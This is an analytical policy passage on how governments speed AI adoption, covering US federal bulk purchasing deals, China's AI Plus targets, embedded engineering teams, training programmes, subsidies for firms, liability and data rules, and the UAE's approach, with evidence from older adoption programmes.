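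A middle-sized country is unlikely to gain from building its own frontier model, but losing access to other countries' models is a serious risk. Europe hopes to be what the Council on Foreign Relations calls a "smart second mover", which works only while the leaders keep selling access to their models. Some middle-sized countries have bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan produces about 90% of some chipmaking materials. A country without such leverage depends more on open-weight models and on having enough chips at home to run its essential services. Its intelligence and cyber agencies may still need the newest American models, which only an ally is likely to get.

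## Which policies speed adoption?

Governments try to speed up the use of AI by buying it for officials, setting national targets, placing engineers in departments, training people, helping firms and changing the rules. Most of these programmes are under three years old, and governments usually publish their spending or the number of people reached, which are easier to measure than whether a service or a firm improved. The best evidence of effects comes from older programmes that helped factories and hospitals adopt earlier technologies.

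### Buying AI in bulk

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, began arranging nearly free trials of AI under a programme called OneGov. GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would charge each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, with training for staff. Anthropic and Google made similar offers. Agencies could try the tools without a long purchasing process, and the companies presumably hoped the agencies would pay more later.

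By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. That is close to the whole federal workforce including the armed forces, but it counts everyone with access, whether or not they used the tools. GSA puts the savings from the AI deals at $1.4 billion, or about $400 per employee, presumably by comparing the nominal price with what the companies normally charge. Agencies would never have bought so many licences at full price, so they would not have spent most of that money anyway.

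The introductory prices began to run out in autumn 2026. The table shows what replaced them (GSA; Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*; Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

| Supplier | Introductory price per agency | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 for a year | 50% off the price of tokens for 27 months, with no minimum purchase |
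| Anthropic | $1 for a year | 40% off the price of tokens, with no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 for a year | The same price, extended to 28 February 2027 |

Paying by the token costs most for the offices that have gone furthest with AI. Suppose the imaginary benefits office gets a 40% discount on Claude Fable 5.2. If it uses the model to read and summarise its 4,000 claims a month, at a list price of twelve cents each, it pays about $290 a month. If it uses agents that read a million tokens to settle each claim, it pays about $29,000 a month, or nearly $350,000 a year. That may still be good value, but a manager who was paying $1 has to find the money in this year's budget. Wilkinson reports that the research firm Gartner considers such costs hard to predict. GSA's buying guide advises agencies to set usage limits, which protect the budget but could stop the redesigned service before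 they affect staff who use AI only to draft letters.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the larger problem is that staff build their work around one tool and resist switching, which weakens the agency's bargaining position at renewal. The large discounts that OpenAI and Anthropic offered suggest that the government kept some bargaining power, although the companies set the list prices being discounted. Tillipman advises agencies to secure terms early and "build the capacity to walk away". An agency could do this by fixing the renewal price before the trial starts and testing a second model on its old cases each year.

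Agencies may also have to drop a vendor they want to keep. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic over a dispute with the Pentagon, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) described agencies that might have to unwind their projects. Eight months later GSA signed the expanded deal with Anthropic.

GSA's figures cover orders, reach and discounts, but not whether any federal service became faster or cheaper. The British trials of Copilot measured somewhat more, and found that it saved a few minutes and changed little about how departments worked. Bulk purchasing does solve the problem of access, which British departments still face, and it costs very little while the supplier subsidizes it.

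### National targets

Governments set targets to get thousands of officials and firms working on the same thing at the same time. China has set the most ambitious targets. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the AI Plus plan, sets a goal of over 70% "penetration" for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It lists six fields, including industry, public services and government.

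The plan doesn't say what the 70% is a share of. Its examples of smart devices include connected cars, home appliances, watches and AI-equipped phones, so the country could get a long way towards the goal as people replace their old phones. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, thinks the numbers are signals to officials and firms about where to put their effort (Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*). Ministries and provinces then write more detailed plans. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims for deep use of three to five general-purpose models in factories.

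In December 2026 Chinese planners reported that AI had passed 80% penetration in key industries, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Xinhua, the state news agency, doesn't define penetration or list the industries, and Ding's warning that a 90% adoption figure probably misleads applies here too. The official count of tokens used each day is a little more informative. TechNode's *China authority says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026) reports a rise of more than 40% since the end of 2025. That is about 100,000 tokens a day for every person in China, enough to read ten long case files, so most of the use must come from software rather than people chatting. Token counts are still an imperfect measure of useful adoption, because a badly designed agent also uses a lot of tokens.

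Nobody can yet separate the plan's effect from what would have happened without it. Chinese hospitals, for example, adopted DeepSeek's models within a few months in early 2025, before the plan existed.

Targets can also produce the wrong results. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them. South Korea had a milder version of this problem. It paid small manufacturers part of the cost of creating "smart factories" and met its target of 30,000 by 2022, but about three-quarters reached only the basic level, which mostly meant recording production data on a computer.

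The EU wants 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, and a firm can count towards that goal by renting some cloud software. The benefits office would meet any such target in its first year, when it had a chatbot but claimants still waited six weeks. Arcesati suggests judging China's plan by output per worker in each industry. For a public office, targets for waiting times and the share of decisions overturned on appeal would be harder to meet without changing how the work is done.

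### Engineers inside departments

Re:State calls its proposal for technical teams inside departments "middle-out". Hill compares it to how large companies fund new ventures, because a team gets more central money as it shows results. He also wants ministers to report on technology once a year, as they do on the public finances.

The idea suits the known obstacles. A team inside the benefits office would find out about the missing payslips in its first week and have the skills to connect the tax records. Suppose it has eight engineers and costs £1 million a year. If it cuts the work on a claim from four hours to three, it frees the equivalent of 30 of the 120 caseworkers, worth about £1.3 million a year at the £44,000 used for the Copilot trial. That more than covers the team's cost, and the team would save more by moving on to a second office.

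Britain's main example is the No. 10 Innovation Fellowship, which brings technologists into government for about a year. Hill says it is already proving the model on a small scale but gives no results. No one has published a comparison of departments with and without such teams. Permanent staff may also not know how to maintain a tool after the fellows who built it leave.

Recruitment limits how fast such schemes can grow. The United States set up a similar one, the Tech Force, to place engineers in federal agencies. In November 2026 Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said the Tech Force had 500 engineers, about half of its first goal.

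Central teams can also build tools that soon become unnecessary. The British government's Incubator for AI built Redbox, a chatbot for officials, and stopped supporting it when departments could buy similar assistants. Building connections to old databases looks like a better use of scarce engineers, because no supplier sells those connections ready-made.

### Training workers and engineers

Singapore trains both groups that Ding emphasizes in his theory. Its SkillsFuture scheme has given every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 it gave those aged 40 or over another S$4,000. For engineers, the national programme AI Singapore runs a nine-month apprenticeship in which trainees study and then build a working AI system for a company. These trainees are close to Ding's description of a good enough engineer, someone who can adapt an existing model to an industry's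 data.

Singapore ranks second in Microsoft's index of AI use, but that doesn't show that the courses worked. Its people are also rich, most have office jobs, and most can use chatbots in English. AI Singapore tests applicants before admitting them, so the apprentices would probably have done well anyway.

South Korea is a better test because AI use there rose suddenly. In 2025 the government announced more science high schools with a focus on AI and a programme to teach AI from elementary school to the workplace, which The Straits Times priced at $1.2 billion (probably Singapore dollars, so a little under US$1 billion). It also gave a cross-ministerial committee the power to coordinate AI policy. Microsoft lists policy first among three causes of the country's rise from 25th to 18th in AI use in the second half of that year.

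The dates don't fit that explanation very well. The government created the committee in September and announced the schools late in the year, so neither can have taught many people by December. The other two causes came earlier. Pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, made with ChatGPT, spread across Korean social media in April. AI had also become much better at Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. South Korea's rise is therefore fairly good evidence that better models increase use, though the training may matter later.

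Finland has taught AI to the general public for longer than almost any other country. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and a technology company launched a free online course, *Elements of AI*, and soon reached their goal of enrolling 1% of Finns. In late 2025 Finland was 28th in Microsoft's ranking, just behind the United States, while its firms were second in the EU for AI use, according to Eurostat. Learning what AI is may not lead people to use chatbots, and Finnish firms had many other reasons to be ahead.

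Training tied to a particular job has better evidence behind it. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train low-paid workers for specific jobs local employers need to fill. Participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34% after training. These programmes screened their applicants and taught more than technical skills, so we can't expect the same result from a short course in writing prompts. Employers can also do a lot to speed adoption themselves. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, 83% of workers used chatbots where their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere, though firms that encourage AI are probably also those where it is most useful.

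### Advice, vouchers and subsidies for firms

The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, directs about €1 billion from existing EU programmes, or about €5 per EU worker, towards AI in ten or so industries and the public sector. Its main tool is a network of over 200 digital innovation hubs, which are to become centres where small firms can get advice and test AI before they pay for it. China has similar national pilot bases, more than 30 according to Xinhua. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building one that will test AI in industrial software in 20 demonstration projects and then publish a model for other firms to copy. Neither programme has been evaluated yet.

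The advice has a precedent in American manufacturing. Since 1988 a national network of centres, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, has sent advisers to small and medium-sized manufacturers. The federal government has recently spent about $175 million a year on it. Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau found that labour productivity grew by 3.4 to 16% more between 1987 and 1992 in the plants it advised than in similar plants without advice. Clifford Lipscomb and colleagues later found smaller and less consistent gains, which were clearest for plants with fewer than 20 workers. They also found that advised plants were more likely to survive.

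Owners who ask for advice may be more ambitious than those who don't, which would inflate both results. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random which Indian textile plants got months of free help from consultants. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Eight or nine years later, the plants that got help had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the others. The consultants taught nothing more advanced than stock control and quality checks, which suggests that a hub should spend more time on a firm's processes than on showing it AI products.

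Voucher schemes are easier to run than advice programmes, but they can fail badly. In 2022 Britain offered small firms up to £5,000 each towards approved software and expected 100,000 to take up the offer. It closed the scheme after about a year, when firms had redeemed around 1% of the vouchers. The list of approved products was short, and firms that don't know how they would use software don't want it even at half price.

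Large payments with conditions work, at least in getting a technology adopted. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors money for using electronic health records, and later cut payments to those that didn't use them. The programme cost over $30 billion. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the money with specialist hospitals that weren't. Among eligible hospitals, the yearly rise in the share with electronic records went from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points. Among ineligible hospitals, it went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The payments therefore account for around 8 points a year, one of the clearest measured effects of any adoption policy.

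Yet hospitals often bought systems that couldn't exchange records with one another, and doctors complained that they spent more time typing. Congress had paid hospitals to use the software, under detailed criteria, and they used it. It could have refused to pay for any system that couldn't send a patient's record to a competing system. The same condition would make sense for AI subsidies, since it is much easier to require shared data formats before firms buy than afterwards.

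Publishing AI adoption rates for each industry and firm size may be the cheapest way to encourage adoption, and a statistics office might do it for almost nothing. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, firms planned to spend more on AI after learning how many competitors had invested.

### Rules on liability, data and purchasing

Clearer rules are supposed to speed adoption because lawyers usually won't approve a system if they can't tell who would pay for its mistakes. New EU rules on defective products cover software, including AI, from 9 December 2026, so a person harmed by a faulty system can claim against its producer. The European Commission also proposed separate rules on AI liability but withdrew them in 2025. China's AI Plus plan asks for "fault tolerance" systems, which let people try applications that may fail and make officials less likely to suffer for approving a sensible pilot.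 It is too early to know whether either approach makes organisations less cautious.

Older studies of data rules found mixed effects. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker compared American states and found that laws restricting how hospitals disclose patient information cut the adoption of electronic records by about a quarter. Idris Adjerid and colleagues later found that privacy laws alone tended to hold back the networks hospitals use to exchange records, but that the networks grew in states that both funded them and required patients' consent. Perhaps patients and hospitals were more willing to share once they knew the terms. Governments should therefore be wary of assuming that weaker privacy rules always speed adoption.

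A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied the one that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Firms that entered it raised 15% more capital over the following two years than similar firms that had not yet entered. The sandbox therefore increased investment in suppliers, but this result doesn't show whether customers adopted their products more quickly.

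Purchasing rules can slow adoption even when the buyer is keen. GSA has drafted a standard clause for AI contracts, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others still objected to the revised version in August, partly because they feared it might exclude open-source AI. These companies have their own interests, but the government shares this one, because an agency that can't use open models loses its best alternative when a supplier raises prices or withdraws.

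### What the United Arab Emirates did first

The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking, and its lead over Singapore grew from 0.8 points in early 2025 to 9 points in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft traces this lead to 2017, when the country appointed the world's first minister for AI and adopted a strategy for nine sectors. It later opened sandboxes, offered special visas to people with AI skills, and issued guidelines based on broad principles. The government had also used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT, so residents were already used to it. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, about 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

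This account is plausible, but it rests on one country. Canada also adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, but it mostly funded research, and Canada was 14th in Microsoft's ranking in late 2025. The contrast with the UAE fits the view that early attention to use speeds adoption. But the UAE is also rich, young and very well connected, and around nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, many of whom moved there to work. These differences may also explain the gap. Trust may result from use as much as cause it. Microsoft has also invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42, so it isn't a neutral judge.

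The ranking counts users, so it doesn't measure how the government uses AI in its own work. In April 2026 the cabinet announced a plan to run AI agents across half of government sectors, services and operations within two years, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage*. A count of agents in 2028 would have the same weakness as China's 70%. Waiting times and error rates from before and after the change would be much better evidence, if the government publishes them.

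### Paying for adoption or for national models

Governments that want wide use of AI also tend to want their own models and data centres, which cost far more than promoting adoption. The EU set aside about €1 billion for Apply AI and aims to raise €20 billion, partly from private investors, for up to five very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. The two leaders in Microsoft's ranking, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, also pay for both adoption and their own models. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Falcon family of open-weight models, and Singapore began a S$70 million project in 2023 to build models for Southeast Asian languages. Even so, most people in both countries use American chatbots.

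Singapore's project falls between the two kinds of spending. Its developers now start from open-weight models made elsewhere and train them further on regional languages. That is much cheaper than building a frontier model, and South Korea's experience suggests that people use AI far more when it works well in their own language. A country whose language the big companies neglect may get more users per dollar this way than from any training course. The approach would do very little for countries where people work in English or Spanish.

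Some spending on computing power also counts as adoption spending, because ministries and hospitals need chips to run models on records that can't leave the country. But governments risk building capacity before anyone needs it. Local governments in China built too many data centres, and the country's current five-year plan tries to fill them by linking them into a national network and sending work to those with room, according to DigiChina.

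The supply of engineers who understand both production lines and language models limits how quickly governments can move money from models to adoption. At $175 million a year, €20 billion would pay the federal share of America's factory advisers for more than a century, but no government could spend that much on advice quickly. Training these engineers takes years, so a government that wants to spend much more on adoption in 2030 has to start paying for them now. In the meantime, it could add computing power in stages, as departments and firms use up the capacity they already have.
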